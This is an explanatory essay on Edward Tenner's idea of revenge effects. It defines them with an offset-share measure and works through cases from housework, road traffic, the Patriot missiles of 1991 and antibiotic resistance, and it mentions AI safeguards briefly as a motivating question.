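# Revenge Effects: When Technologies Produce the Opposite of Their Intended Result

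## What a revenge effect is and how to measure one

A revenge effect is a consequence of a technology that works against the purpose people adopted it for. The American historian Edward Tenner introduced the term in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), which collects cases from medicine, the environment, farming, office work and sport. Researchers in flood control, forestry and road safety have described similar patterns, often under different names.

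The same worry arises about artificial intelligence (AI) safeguards, which are measures for stopping an AI system from causing harm, such as safety training, output filters, tests before release or rules on developers. Some safeguards are aimed at misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Estimating how likely safeguards are to worsen the dangers they address depends partly on knowing how often earlier protective technologies did so, and counting such cases requires a fairly strict definition of a revenge effect.

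### Side effects, trade-offs and revenge effects

Tenner uses chemotherapy to distinguish revenge effects from side effects. In a passage quoted in *Why Things Bite Back* (Merrill, 1999), a review that shares the book's title, he counts a second, equally lethal cancer caused by the treatment as a revenge effect, but not baldness. Baldness is a side effect, an unwanted consequence unrelated to the treatment's purpose. The second cancer defeats that purpose, which is to keep the patient from dying of cancer.

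A trade-off also differs from a revenge effect. *When Technology Takes Revenge*, an article on the decision-making website Farnam Street, reproduces Tenner's example. If the law requires safety equipment that raises air fares, passengers pay more and get more safety, which is a trade-off. A law requiring a separate seat for every infant, with a child restraint and a child's fare, could have a revenge effect. Many families might drive instead, and more children could die in transport than if parents had kept holding babies on their laps. Tenner offered this as a supposition and had no count of deaths to support it.

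Readers of Tenner disagree about how much damage a revenge effect has to do. Merrill requires only that the consequence partly negate the advantage, while Farnam Street requires it to reverse the benefit for at least a small group of users. Lears, in *The Gremlin in the Machine*, another review of the book, also includes consequences that merely "create new problems", which many side effects do. *Is Technology Our Enemy?*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, defines "bite-back" even more broadly, as any unexpected and unintended effect of an innovation, including pleasant ones. Almost every invention has such effects, so that definition is too broad to be useful. The chemotherapy example gives a better test, which is whether the consequence works against the purpose, and the extent to which it does so can be measured separately.

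Tenner's burglar-alarm case shows why revenge effects are hard to measure. In the early 1990s, the Philadelphia police received 157,000 calls from automatic security systems over three years, and only 3,000 of them, fewer than one in fifty, were real. The rest amounted to about 140 useless calls a day. In the passage Merrill quotes, Tenner estimated that the police time lost was equivalent to 58 full-time officers.

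The alarms still worked for the households that had them. Whether they made the city as a whole safer depends on what those 58 officers would otherwise have been doing. Tenner wrote only that the alarms "may have promoted crime elsewhere", and Merrill thinks that overall security may well have declined. Neither estimates how many crimes the officers would have prevented, or how many burglars saw an alarm box and moved on. The demand on police time is therefore well documented, but the net effect on the city's security is unknown.

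### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in 1936. According to Tenner's *A World of Unintended Consequences*, Merton promised a full monograph but abandoned it, perhaps because it would have had to cover everything. Tenner similarly gave up a planned book on the unintended consequences of social policy and kept to technology. In *When Readers Bite Back* (*Invention & Technology*, 1997), he wrote that this was partly because he would have ended up judging dozens of political disputes.

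Merton's original word was "unanticipated". In his later *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used it interchangeably with "unintended", which has since largely replaced it. "Unintended" is the broader word, because it also covers results that people foresee but do not aim for. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, knows its likely side effects and has weighed them against the cure.

It seems better to leave foresight out of the definition of a revenge effect. Whether anyone foresaw the harm matters a great deal for blame, and for judging whether the adopters made a reasonable bet, but it does not change the size of the harm. Farnam Street quotes Tenner as writing that new devices react with real people "in ways we could not foresee". But in *Why Things Bite Back*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, he called antibiotic resistance inevitable, and resistance is one of the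 standard examples of a revenge effect.

Tenner began collecting examples of revenge effects well before he had a name for them. He had trained as a historian of Europe and become science editor at Princeton University Press, and in the 1980s he started a folder of clippings labelled "Pushing the Envelope", after the test pilots' phrase for flying beyond an aircraft's official limits. He thought ordinary people did something similar. He told Invention & Technology that early buyers of cars with antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers who used the brakes to drive faster and in worse conditions. His other starting point was the office, where people printed more than before, although forecasters had promised that networked computers would do away with paper. Tenner wrote an essay about this, "The Paradoxical Proliferation of Paper", which Lears dates to eight years before his own review of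 the book.

That history limits what the book can prove, because someone who collects clippings about things going wrong will find plenty even if such cases are rare. The collection is good evidence that revenge effects exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Eugene Rosa, a professor of environmental policy at Washington State University, argued in a letter to Invention & Technology that people are equally bad at predicting good and bad surprises, and that Tenner had studied mostly the bad ones. Tenner admitted the slant and attributed it partly to length. He also argued that good surprises are different in kind, because they come from people responding inventively to the unexpected, whereas revenge effects come from a failure to imagine how technical, biological and social systems will interact.

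One of the ideas that first prompted Tenner's work was that seat belts and antilock brakes are futile because drivers respond by taking more risks. He has since become less convinced of it. In Harvard Magazine's *Essays from Edward Tenner* (2025), an excerpt from the introduction to his collected essays, he writes that car-safety statistics suggest the idea is wrong as a general long-term rule, though it may hold while a device is still new.

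### The offset share

The quantity to measure is the offset share, the part of the expected benefit that a revenge effect cancels:

offset share = 1 − (net benefit ÷ expected benefit)

The expected benefit is the gain the technology would bring if nobody and nothing reacted to it. The net benefit is the gain that remains after any reactions. Both are relative to what would have happened without the technology.

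A hypothetical town would have 1,000 burglaries next year without alarms. Based on how well alarms work in the houses that have them, they should prevent 200 of those burglaries.

| Burglaries with alarms | Net benefit | Offset share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 250 | −25% | Bonus |
| 800 | 200 | 0% | As expected |
| 860 | 140 | 30% | Erosion |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | Exact cancellation |
| 1,050 | −50 | 125% | Reversal |

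A bonus could occur if burglars met so many alarms that they left town, sparing the unprotected houses too. Erosion would be likely if some burglars moved on to those houses instead. If false alarms also kept the police so busy that burglary became less risky for burglars everywhere, the total could climb past 1,000. That would be a reversal, because the town would have more burglaries than it would have had without alarms. Under erosion the alarms still prevent some burglaries and may be worth their price, but under reversal the town would do better to switch them off even if they were free.

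The formula relies on an estimate of the expected benefit, which may be wrong. If the alarms could only ever have prevented 140 burglaries, a count of 860 means they worked as well as they could, and the 30% reflects an overly optimistic forecast. An alarm that never rings would score 100%, even though nobody had reacted to it. A claim of erosion therefore needs separate evidence of the reaction, such as a rise in burglaries at houses without alarms. Errors in the forecast don't affect whether the formula shows a reversal, as long as the expected benefit was positive, because the offset share exceeds 100% exactly when the net benefit is below zero.

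Using the formula requires naming the technology's purpose first, because the purpose determines what to count. The alarms are meant to prevent burglaries, so the measure is the number of burglaries. Neighbours' lost sleep is a real harm, but it is a side effect and should be counted separately.

The comparison with what would have happened otherwise causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose the town had 900 burglaries last year, and unemployment would have pushed the figure to 1,000 this year without alarms. The town installs alarms and records 950. That is 50 more than last year, which a local newspaper could present as a reversal, but 50 fewer than the town would have had without alarms. The offset share is 75%, which is heavy erosion but still a benefit. Since nobody can observe the town without its alarms, researchers have to estimate how many burglaries it would have had, using a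 randomised trial if they can run one or data from similar towns if they cannot.

A measurement also needs a boundary, because the result can depend on which places or people it covers. Burglaries may fall in houses with alarms, stay level across the town and rise in the next town. Similarly, Tenner's rule on infant seats could both reduce deaths aboard aircraft and increase deaths among travelling children.

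A revenge effect can look larger or smaller depending on the period studied. A colleague once took Tenner out on an icy back road to demonstrate new antilock brakes, and a study of only the first winter would include a lot of that sort of driving. Over ten years the novelty wears off, and the share of the safety benefit offset by such driving may shrink. Other harms appear later. Tenner told Invention & Technology that theatres once relied on asbestos curtains to protect against catastrophic fire. Asbestos is now notorious for causing cancer, but an assessment made soon after a theatre hung its curtain would have found only the benefit.

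### Whose purpose counts

The asbestos curtain also shows a problem with the definition, which depends on how we describe a technology's purpose. The cancers are a side effect if the curtain was meant to stop fires, but a revenge effect if it was meant to keep people in theatres alive.

Francis Spufford made this objection when he reviewed Tenner's book for the London Review of Books. He called Tenner "tellingly fuzzy" about the difference between a revenge effect and a side effect, because the distinction depends on how one frames the process and which intention one treats as significant. His example is Tenner's claim that technology in sports equipment and sports medicine has made sport more boring. The boredom is a revenge effect only if the innovators were trying to make sport more interesting. If they wanted to win or to avoid injury, it is a side effect. Lears runs into the same problem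 with office computers that put white-collar staff out of work. On Tenner's definition, the job losses are not a revenge effect, since the computers may be cutting costs as their buyers wished. They would become one if the remaining employees were too few or too dispirited to get the work done.

Part of the objection goes away if the assessor writes down the purpose and the boundary before looking at the results, as researchers name a clinical trial's main outcome before enrolling the first patient. Two people who accept the same statement should then reach the same verdict, and neither can rename the purpose afterwards to produce a reversal or hide one. For example, Spufford describes how fast medical evacuation, copied from the Vietnam War, sharply cut the number of Americans who died of head injuries before reaching hospital, and how many more people with severe brain damage needed daily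 care as a result. Someone who declared afterwards that the purpose had been to reduce the number of people living with brain damage could call the programme a reversal, even though its organisers were trying to prevent deaths and succeeded.

A technology often has several purposes, held by different people, and writing one down does not settle whether it was the right one to choose. The companies that might have delivered the paperless office included Hewlett-Packard, which made its laser printers faster and more efficient, and Xerox, which promoted the idea for a while and then, in Tenner's telling, saw that its real business was documents. Both benefited when offices used more paper. The increase was a revenge effect for the offices that bought computers to save paper, and perhaps for nobody else. The most an assessor can do is take the purpose from the people who introduced the technology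 and give a second figure for anyone whose stake in it was plainly different. Spufford is right that this still requires judgment, but other people can at least see the judgment and argue with it.

Spufford also doubted that Tenner had found a common mechanism for revenge effects, and this objection is harder to answer. Tenner's general explanation is that modern technologies form tightly coupled systems, whose parts are so closely linked that trouble in one spreads to the rest. Lifeguards can clear a crowded beach when a storm approaches, but in a stadium with gates and turnstiles, one person's fall can start a crush. When farmers spray a crop, the surviving beetles breed without competitors, so spraying selects for beetles that can withstand it. Selection plays no part when a telephone network gets stuck in a software loop. One can calculate an offset share for both cases, and even rank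 them, but studying the beetles doesn't help predict what the next telephone network will do.

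## Repeating, recomplicating, regenerating and two other kinds

Tenner sorted revenge effects into five kinds. In a repeating effect, a task becomes easier, so people do more of it and save little or no time. In a recomplicating effect, a technology removes one difficulty but makes the whole task more complicated. In a regenerating effect, an attempt to remove a problem multiplies it or brings it back stronger. A rearranging effect moves the problem to another place, time or group of people. In a recongesting effect, new capacity fills up until it is as crowded as the old.

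| Kind | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Do people now do the task more often, or to a higher standard? | Washing machines |
| Recomplicating | Does doing the task once now take more steps or more learning? | Telephone menus |
| Regenerating | Has the attack on the problem produced more of the same problem? | Pesticides that kill a pest's predators |
| Rearranging | Did the problem shrink here and grow somewhere else? | Air conditioning |
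| Recongesting | Did other users fill the added room? | Ring roads |

Repeating and recongesting effects are easy to confuse because both involve people doing more of something. They differ in whether the problem could still occur if only one person had the technology. A driver with a new motorway to herself would have a fast trip, so the recongesting effect comes from the other drivers. A household with the only washing machine in town could still fill the time it saved with extra washing, which is a repeating effect.

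Telling a rearranging effect from a regenerating one requires measuring the total problem across all the places it occurs. If a spray drives insects into the next field, the total number of insects stays the same. If the spray kills the insects' natural predators, which Farnam Street notes pesticides can do, the total may rise.

A single technology can have several of these effects. In *Things Bite Back*, a University of Houston radio essay on Tenner's book, John Lienhard describes keyhole surgery to remove the gall bladder. The operation is much less invasive than the old one, so far more people have it, which is a repeating effect. Surgeons also have to steer miniature instruments by a grainy picture on a screen, and they make more mistakes, which is a recomplicating effect. Insurance costs also rise, so people who never have the operation help to pay for it. Lienhard gives no figures,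 and patients may be better off on balance.

### Housework

Researchers have measured the repeating effect of household appliances for decades, and they disagree about its size. In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek found that American women without paid jobs spent about 55 hours a week on housework in 1966, compared with about 52 for women in 1924. Most households acquired electric appliances between those years.

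The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who wrote *More Work for Mother* (1983), reported much the same in *Less Work For Mother?*, an essay in Invention & Technology. She put the average housewife's work at 50 to 60 hours a week both in the early twentieth century and half a century later. Women with full-time jobs had cut their housework to 35 hours.

Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, even though nobody was scrubbing sheets on a washboard any more, because households washed more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Teenagers changed their underwear daily rather than only at weekends. By the 1980s, according to Cowan, the average housewife was washing about ten times the weight of laundry that her mother had.

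Rising standards were only part of the reason. Many families, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. The electric washer made it cheaper to do the work at home, where the housewife did it unpaid. Her hours could therefore rise even if the total labour spent on the family's washing fell.

The vacuum cleaner arrived just as domestic servants were becoming scarcer. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants in the United States fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households grew from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. In better-off homes, wives took over the cleaning from maids, using a vacuum cleaner instead of a broom. Poorer families moved into larger homes and bought carpets. People who had once beaten their rugs twice a year now cleaned them weekly or even daily.

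Cowan also counts the car as a household appliance. As more housewives learned to drive, shops stopped delivering and doctors stopped visiting. One time-use researcher reported in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. This is also a rearranging effect, because the grocer used to do the driving.

Later researchers have challenged the claim that housework hours stayed level. Vanek took her early figures from published tables summarising week-long diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected between 1924 and 1932. Many of the original diaries survived in the National Archives. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, compared these with recent diaries and rejected Vanek's conclusion.

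Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old diary studies to modern surveys and estimated hours for all women of prime working age, employed or not. Their weekly housework fell by about six hours from 1900 to 1965 and by another 12 from 1965 to 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours over the century.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different women. Vanek's comparison covers full-time housewives, a group that shrank as wives took jobs, and those who stayed at home may have had the most housework. Ramey's average also includes the women who took jobs. Her figures are still puzzling if appliances were expected to save time, because the machines spread mostly between 1920 and 1960 but hours fell only slightly before 1965. The larger fall came later, when many more wives had jobs and men were doing more at home.

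The time saving seems to have been heavily eroded. Nobody knows how many hours the machines would have saved if standards had stayed where they were in 1920, so the share that was offset can't be reliably estimated. In return for the lost time, families got benefits such as clean shirts and much less exhausting work. A repeating effect can cancel most of the time saved and still leave people better off.

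Scientists who use AI report something similar. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Ideas have become easier to produce, while testing them still takes time. A laboratory could be testing more hypotheses than before and still fall further behind, so a longer backlog does not mean that the time saved was wasted.

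### Telephone menus and medical records

Tenner's example of a recomplicating effect is the telephone. Push buttons were faster than rotary dials, but, as Merrill recounts, companies then added voice menus and extra dialling codes, so callers may now spend longer pressing buttons than they once spent turning the dial. The buttons made the menus possible because callers can use them to send instructions after the call has connected. Lears describes the broader pattern as a shift from using tools to managing them.

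Electronic health records solve problems with paper charts, which get lost and which only one person can read at a time. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, by Sinsky and colleagues (2016), observers followed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. During office hours, the doctors spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Those who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work at night, mostly on the records.

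Those figures don't show how much of the burden is due to the computer, since doctors had paperwork before. In *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Time Efficiency of Physicians and Nurses*, Poissant and colleagues (2005) reviewed studies that compared paper and computer records. With bedside computers, nurses spent about a quarter less time on documentation, while doctors spent 17.5% more. That is a reversal for doctors if the computers were meant to save them time. One likely reason is that many doctors had dictated or scribbled their notes and now had to type them and fill in fields. Hospitals also wanted legible prescriptions and complete bills, which may have justified the extra typing.

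### New roads and new traffic

Economists have measured recongesting effects unusually well for motorways. They estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which driving rises when a city's total length of lanes rises by 1%. This is difficult because planners build roads where they expect traffic, so a correlation between roads and driving doesn't show which caused the other.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, avoided this problem by using a 1947 plan for the US interstate highways, the railway routes of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. These help to predict where the highways run today, but the people who drew them were not responding to modern traffic. They estimated an elasticity of 1.03 for interstate highways in cities. The additional traffic came from residents driving more, from lorries and other commercial vehicles, and from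 people moving to the area. Little of it came from other roads.

The elasticity converts easily into an offset share. Suppose a city adds 1% to its motorway lanes in order to thin out the traffic. If nobody drove more, traffic per lane would fall by about 1%. With an elasticity of *e*, driving rises by *e*%, so traffic per lane falls by only about (1 − *e*)%, and

offset share ≈ 1 − (1 − *e*) = *e*

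Duranton and Turner's estimate therefore implies an offset share of about 103%, which is too close to 100% to count as a clear reversal. Hymel (2019), in *If You Build It, They Will Drive*, found elasticities of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 for American urban areas, and estimated that congestion returns to its old level in about five years. Hsu and Zhang (2014), in *The Fundamental Law of Highway Congestion Revisited*, found elasticities of about 1.2 to 1.3 for Japan's urban expressways. They argue that this is partly because new expressways reach new places as well as adding capacity, and so attract trips that nobody made before.

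Traffic can get worse even with no new drivers, as the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. In a textbook version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

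Now the government builds a very fast link between the midpoints of the routes. Each driver can take one narrow stretch, cross the link and take the other narrow stretch. Once all 4,000 do so, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than before the link was built. Nobody gains by switching back alone, because a route with a wide stretch would take 85 minutes.

Braess's example proves that reversal is possible, but not how often it happens on real roads. In most of the measured cases, an expanded motorway ends up about as crowded as before but carries more people. The expansion may therefore have met the goal of letting more people reach the city, even though it didn't produce the free-flowing traffic that some planners promised.

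### Heat moved outdoors

An air conditioner takes heat out of a room and releases it outside, along with the heat from its own electricity use. A machine that uses one unit of electricity to remove three units of heat releases four units outside. Salamanca and colleagues (2014), in *Anthropogenic Heating of the Urban Environment Due to Air Conditioning*, simulated a very hot period in Phoenix, Arizona. The waste heat had little effect on the air temperature near the ground during the day, but at night it warmed some parts of the city by more than 1°C.

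For people indoors, the extra heat outside offsets only a small share of the benefit of air conditioning, because the cooling is much greater than the warming. Neighbours without air conditioning get only the extra heat. Farnam Street describes a similar effect underground, where cooled subway trains heat the platforms on which passengers wait. Whether air conditioning has a revenge effect therefore depends on who is counted, and an average over everyone could hide a serious loss for the people who can least afford to cool their homes.

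Moving a problem can also change how bad it is. In his 1997 interview with Invention & Technology, Tenner suggested that if alarms make parked cars hard to steal, thieves may take occupied cars at gunpoint. A city could then have fewer car thefts and more people hurt. Tenner gave no numbers for this, and a full assessment would require data on how many thieves switched and how many gave up stealing cars.

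### Patriot missiles over Tel Aviv

Tenner's best-known regenerating effect outside medicine and farming comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel, and Patriot crews tried to shoot them down. According to Merrill's summary of the book, there is evidence that Tel Aviv suffered more damage after the Patriots arrived, even though Iraq launched fewer Scuds. The debris from a successful hit may have been more destructive than an intact Scud. Tenner called such responses "hydralike", after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

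The claim probably goes back to Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who testified to Congress in April 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scud-Buster's Effectiveness Questioned*, Postol said that 13 Scuds fell in the Tel Aviv area before the Patriots came, damaging 2,698 apartments. Patriots then intercepted 11 Scuds, and 7,778 apartments were damaged. That is about 208 apartments per Scud before and 707 per interception after, but the comparison is unfair because the second figure leaves out Scuds that no Patriot intercepted. Under questioning, he conceded that the assessment was speculative and that the data might not have distinguished a broken window from a destroyed apartment.

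Human Rights Watch's *Means and Methods of Attack and Defense* describes three plausible ways, identified by Postol, that Patriots could cause harm. A Patriot that destroyed a Scud still sent debris down on the city. One that cut a Scud into large pieces could spread the damage over several sites, sometimes with the warhead intact. A Patriot could also miss, or chase falling debris, and hit the ground with about a thousand pounds of metal and explosive. The army had designed the system to defend small areas such as airfields, and over Tel Aviv it often met the Scuds almost directly above their targets.

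Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund (1993) compiled better counts in *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War*. Of the 39 Scuds that reached Israel, 12 arrived before the first Patriot battery was working and 27 afterwards. Merrill's summary wrongly says that more arrived in the earlier period. Lewis et al. divided the harm in each period by the number of Scuds that arrived in it.

| Harm per Scud | Before Patriot | After Patriot |
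|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured directly | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Apartments damaged | 233 | 334 |
| Apartments seriously damaged or destroyed | 37 | 34 |

Casualties per Scud rose by about half, while serious damage to apartments fell slightly. Lewis and colleagues found none of these differences statistically significant, because so few missiles hit inhabited areas. A single Scud that landed between apartment buildings on 22 January killed one person directly and injured 84. Without it, the later casualty rate would be about 3.6 per Scud, lower than before the Patriots.

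That Scud may itself have been a revenge effect. Israeli officials speculated that a Patriot had exploded at its tail, knocking it off course and leaving the warhead intact. If so, the incident is evidence against the Patriots, though nobody knows where the Scud would otherwise have landed.

Other differences between the two periods also complicate the comparison. In the first two attacks, residents had at most a few seconds' warning. Later they generally had a few minutes, thanks to American satellites, and the Scuds became less accurate towards the end of the war. Both changes should have reduced casualties even without Patriots, so the higher rate looks worse for the Patriots. On the other hand, Israel was lucky in the first attack. One Scud landed at the edge of an empty lot, and two others hit a shopping mall under construction and a leather factory, both probably deserted at 2 a.m.

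The two sides also disagreed about which Scuds to count. Robert Stein, a manager at Raytheon, the company that made the Patriot, argued that very few of the early Scuds had fallen on Tel Aviv. By his count, those few caused more heavy damage per Scud than the later ones. Postol excluded Scuds that had missed the cities and done no damage, and found more heavy damage per Scud after the Patriots arrived. Lewis and colleagues found Postol's method unsatisfactory, because some of the early Scuds might have missed the cities too. But they calculated that, even on Stein's figures, casualties per Scud were higher after the Patriots arrived.

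The net effect is hard to judge because no one knows how many warheads the Patriots stopped. The US Army first claimed a success rate of 96%, then cut it to 40% for Israel, or at most seven of the 17 Scuds that Patriots engaged there. Lewis and colleagues calculated that even on the Army's revised figures, the Patriots would have reduced casualties by no more than 13 to 30%. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found strong evidence of a kill in only about 9% of engagements across the whole war. Any benefit has to be weighed against the damage from at least four Patriots that hit the ground in Israel and exploded. Three Israeli experts put the number that fell at eight, nine and 11.

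Postol's later argument that the Patriots had destroyed no warheads at all relied heavily on television footage, and experts told GAO (1992) that such videos were not a reliable way to count hits and misses.

At most, the evidence shows that the Patriots did little to reduce harm on the ground. They may have increased it, but Tenner's example does not establish that they did. They did better at helping to keep Israel out of the war. Lewis and colleagues consider Israelis' belief that the Patriots were protecting them crucial to that outcome.

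### Whether the kinds share a mechanism

Dividing revenge effects into five kinds does not resolve Spufford's objection that no common mechanism links cases as different as resistant pests and a faulty telephone network. In his London Review of Books essay, he conceded only that classifying revenge effects partly explains them.

The cases above support Spufford's point. Tenner's kinds describe what happened to the problem, and effects of the same kind can have very different causes. Resistant pests are a regenerating effect caused by natural selection, while the Patriots, if Tenner was right about them, had a regenerating effect because broken missiles fall on whatever is below. The same cause can also produce effects of different kinds. Extra laundry is a repeating effect and extra traffic a recongesting one, but both occur because people do more of something when it becomes cheaper or quicker.

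The cause of a revenge effect is a better guide than its kind to whether a technology will do more harm than good. When the benefit attracts the extra use, the attraction weakens as the benefit disappears. Drivers come to a new motorway because it is faster, and once it is no faster they have little reason to keep coming. Repeating and recongesting effects therefore usually go no further than eroding the benefit or cancelling it almost exactly. The main exceptions arise when people ignore the delays they impose on others, as Braess's drivers do.

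Recomplicating effects also usually erode a technology's benefit without reversing it, as long as people can go back to the old way. Someone who dislikes lights that only work through an app can fit an ordinary switch. A doctor whose hospital has bought a records system can't go back, and in that case the measured time lost exceeded the time saved. Rearranging effects can reverse the benefit if the problem moves somewhere it does more harm, as it would if carjacking replaced car theft.

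Regenerating effects have the clearest route to reversal, because the problem itself can grow. But resistance to a pesticide is not enough to cause a reversal. The crop would have had pests without the spray, so when the spray stops working, the farmer is back where he started, apart from the money he spent on it. The crop ends up worse off only if something else also happens, such as the loss of the predators that used to eat the pests.

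## Antibiotics: killing the susceptible and leaving the resistant

Antibiotic resistance arises in the same way as the pesticide resistance just described and is probably the most familiar regenerating effect. Researchers have estimated its death toll more carefully than that of most of Tenner's examples, so it is possible to judge whether resistance has eroded the benefit of antibiotics or reversed it.

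### How a drug selects for resistance

Bacteria become resistant in two main ways. A mutation can change the protein that a drug attacks, so the drug no longer binds to it. A bacterium can also acquire a resistance gene from another bacterium, sometimes one of a different species. Many such genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2010) describes how genes for resistance to trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections, usually spread on mobile pieces of DNA that can carry several resistance genes at once.

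Either event can happen when no drug is present. A drug then kills most of the susceptible bacteria, and the resistant ones multiply, using the space and food their competitors leave behind. The patient may later pass the resistant bacteria on to other people.

A model with two strains shows how fast this can go. The odds of resistance are the number of resistant cells divided by the number of susceptible ones, and each course of treatment multiplies them by the ratio of the survival rates:

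odds after = odds before × (share of resistant cells surviving ÷ share of susceptible cells surviving)

Suppose one cell in a million is resistant, and the drug kills 99.9% of susceptible cells but no resistant ones. A resistant cell is then 1,000 times as likely to survive as a susceptible one (1 ÷ 0.001).

| Stage | Susceptible cells | Resistant cells | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
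| After the first course | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After regrowth | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second course | 1 million | 1 million | About half |

If the bacteria grew back again, a third course would kill only about half of them.

In a real infection, the immune system usually finishes off the survivors, so one course is often enough. But the drug also reaches bacteria living harmlessly in the gut and nose and on the skin, where the survivors do grow back. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer, Gleason and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that species such as *E. coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus* get most of their exposure to antibiotics while doctors are treating something else. The same bacteria may cause the patient's next infection. *Effect of antibiotic prescribing in primary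 care on antimicrobial resistance in individual patients* (Costelloe and colleagues, 2010) found that the odds of resistance in urinary bacteria were 2.5 times as high in the two months after a course of antibiotics, and about 1.3 times as high over a year.

The arithmetic also explains why doctors treat some infections with several drugs at once. If one cell in a million is resistant to the first drug, one in a million is resistant to the second, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one in a trillion is resistant to both. Resistance in HIV, a virus subject to the same kind of selection, became much less common after doctors began combining three drugs in the mid-1990s, as Pennings (2026) describes in *Drug resistance reversal*.

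Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945, a few years after the drug came into use. He feared that people would one day buy penicillin in shops and take too little of it. In his example, a man half-treats his sore throat and infects his wife with resistant streptococci. She develops pneumonia, and penicillin fails to save her. Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, who helped develop penicillin at Oxford, had reported in 1940 that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys it.

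Fleming's explanation was only partly right. A low dose can let slightly resistant cells survive and become more resistant in stages, but resistance still spreads in the example above, where every patient takes a full dose. Careful patients can therefore slow resistance but not prevent it. Doctors kept prescribing despite the warning, which was a reasonable risk if the drugs would save many more lives than would later be lost to resistance.

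### Why resistance recedes slowly

When people stop using a drug, susceptible bacteria regain ground only if resistance slows the growth of the bacteria that have it. It often does. A mutated protein may work less well than the original, and a plasmid takes energy to copy. Biologists measure this cost through relative fitness, *w*, which is the number of times a resistant cell divides while a susceptible one divides once. After *t* generations without the drug,

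odds after = odds before × 2^(−(1 − *w*)*t*)

Undoing one course in the example requires the odds to fall a thousandfold, which takes about 10 ÷ (1 − *w*) generations. In *The fitness cost of horizontally transferred and mutational antimicrobial resistance*, Vanacker, Lenuzza and Rasigade (2023) calculated how long this takes in *E. coli* dividing every 20 minutes. If resistance reduces fitness by 10%, it takes about 100 generations, or 33 hours. If resistance reduces fitness by 1%, it takes about 1,000 generations, or two weeks.

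Bacteria in the gut generally divide much more slowly than that. If they divide once a day and resistance reduces fitness by 1%, reversing the effect of both courses would take about five and a half years, and a third course in the meantime would set the recovery back by 1,000 generations.

Resistance often reduces a bacterium's fitness only slightly. Vanacker and colleagues pooled 46 laboratory studies of *E. coli* and found that each additional mutated resistance gene reduced fitness by 3.7%, and each additional acquired gene by 1.1%. *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) covered more species and reported larger average reductions, of 21% for mutations and 9% for plasmids. However, the six plasmids in its sample that gave resistance to only one family of drugs did not reduce fitness on average.

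These figures may be too high for bacteria outside the laboratory. Vanacker and colleagues found signs of publication bias. *Ecology-based approach to predict no-effect antibiotic concentrations* (2025), which compiled 220 measurements, notes that the disadvantage of carrying resistance can also shrink over time as plasmids evolve to become less of a burden. If the disadvantage reaches zero, the formula predicts that susceptible bacteria will never return by this route.

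### What happened when people used less

Several countries have tested the prediction by cutting their use of a drug, with very different results. Most of the figures below come from Pennings, and the sulfonamide resistance rates from *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* (2018).

| Drug and setting | Change in use | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoparcin, Danish chickens | Ban in 1995 | About 75%, falling to 5% or less within a few years |
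| Colistin, Chinese pigs | Ban in 2017 | Nearly 50% in 2015, below 5% in 2018 |
| Macrolides, Finland | About 40% lower | 19% in 1993, 8.6% in 1996 |
| Quinolones, Israel | About 50% lower | 12%, falling briefly to 9% |
| Trimethoprim, Kronoberg County, Sweden | 85% lower for two years | No detectable change in trend |
| Sulfonamides, United Kingdom | About 97% lower | 39.2% in 1991, 45.8% in 1999 |

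We can't tell from the list how often such programmes succeed. Pennings set out to collect successes and warns that researchers may never publish their failures. Some of the successes are also less clear than they look. Colistin resistance in Chinese pigs, for instance, had started falling before the ban.

The British sulfonamide result is the most discouraging, because doctors had almost stopped prescribing the drugs. Pennings suggests several explanations. Resistance may not have put the bacteria at a disadvantage, or vets may have kept selecting for it by using the drugs on animals. The resistance genes may also have shared plasmids with genes for resistance to other drugs, so that using those drugs selected for sulfonamide resistance too.

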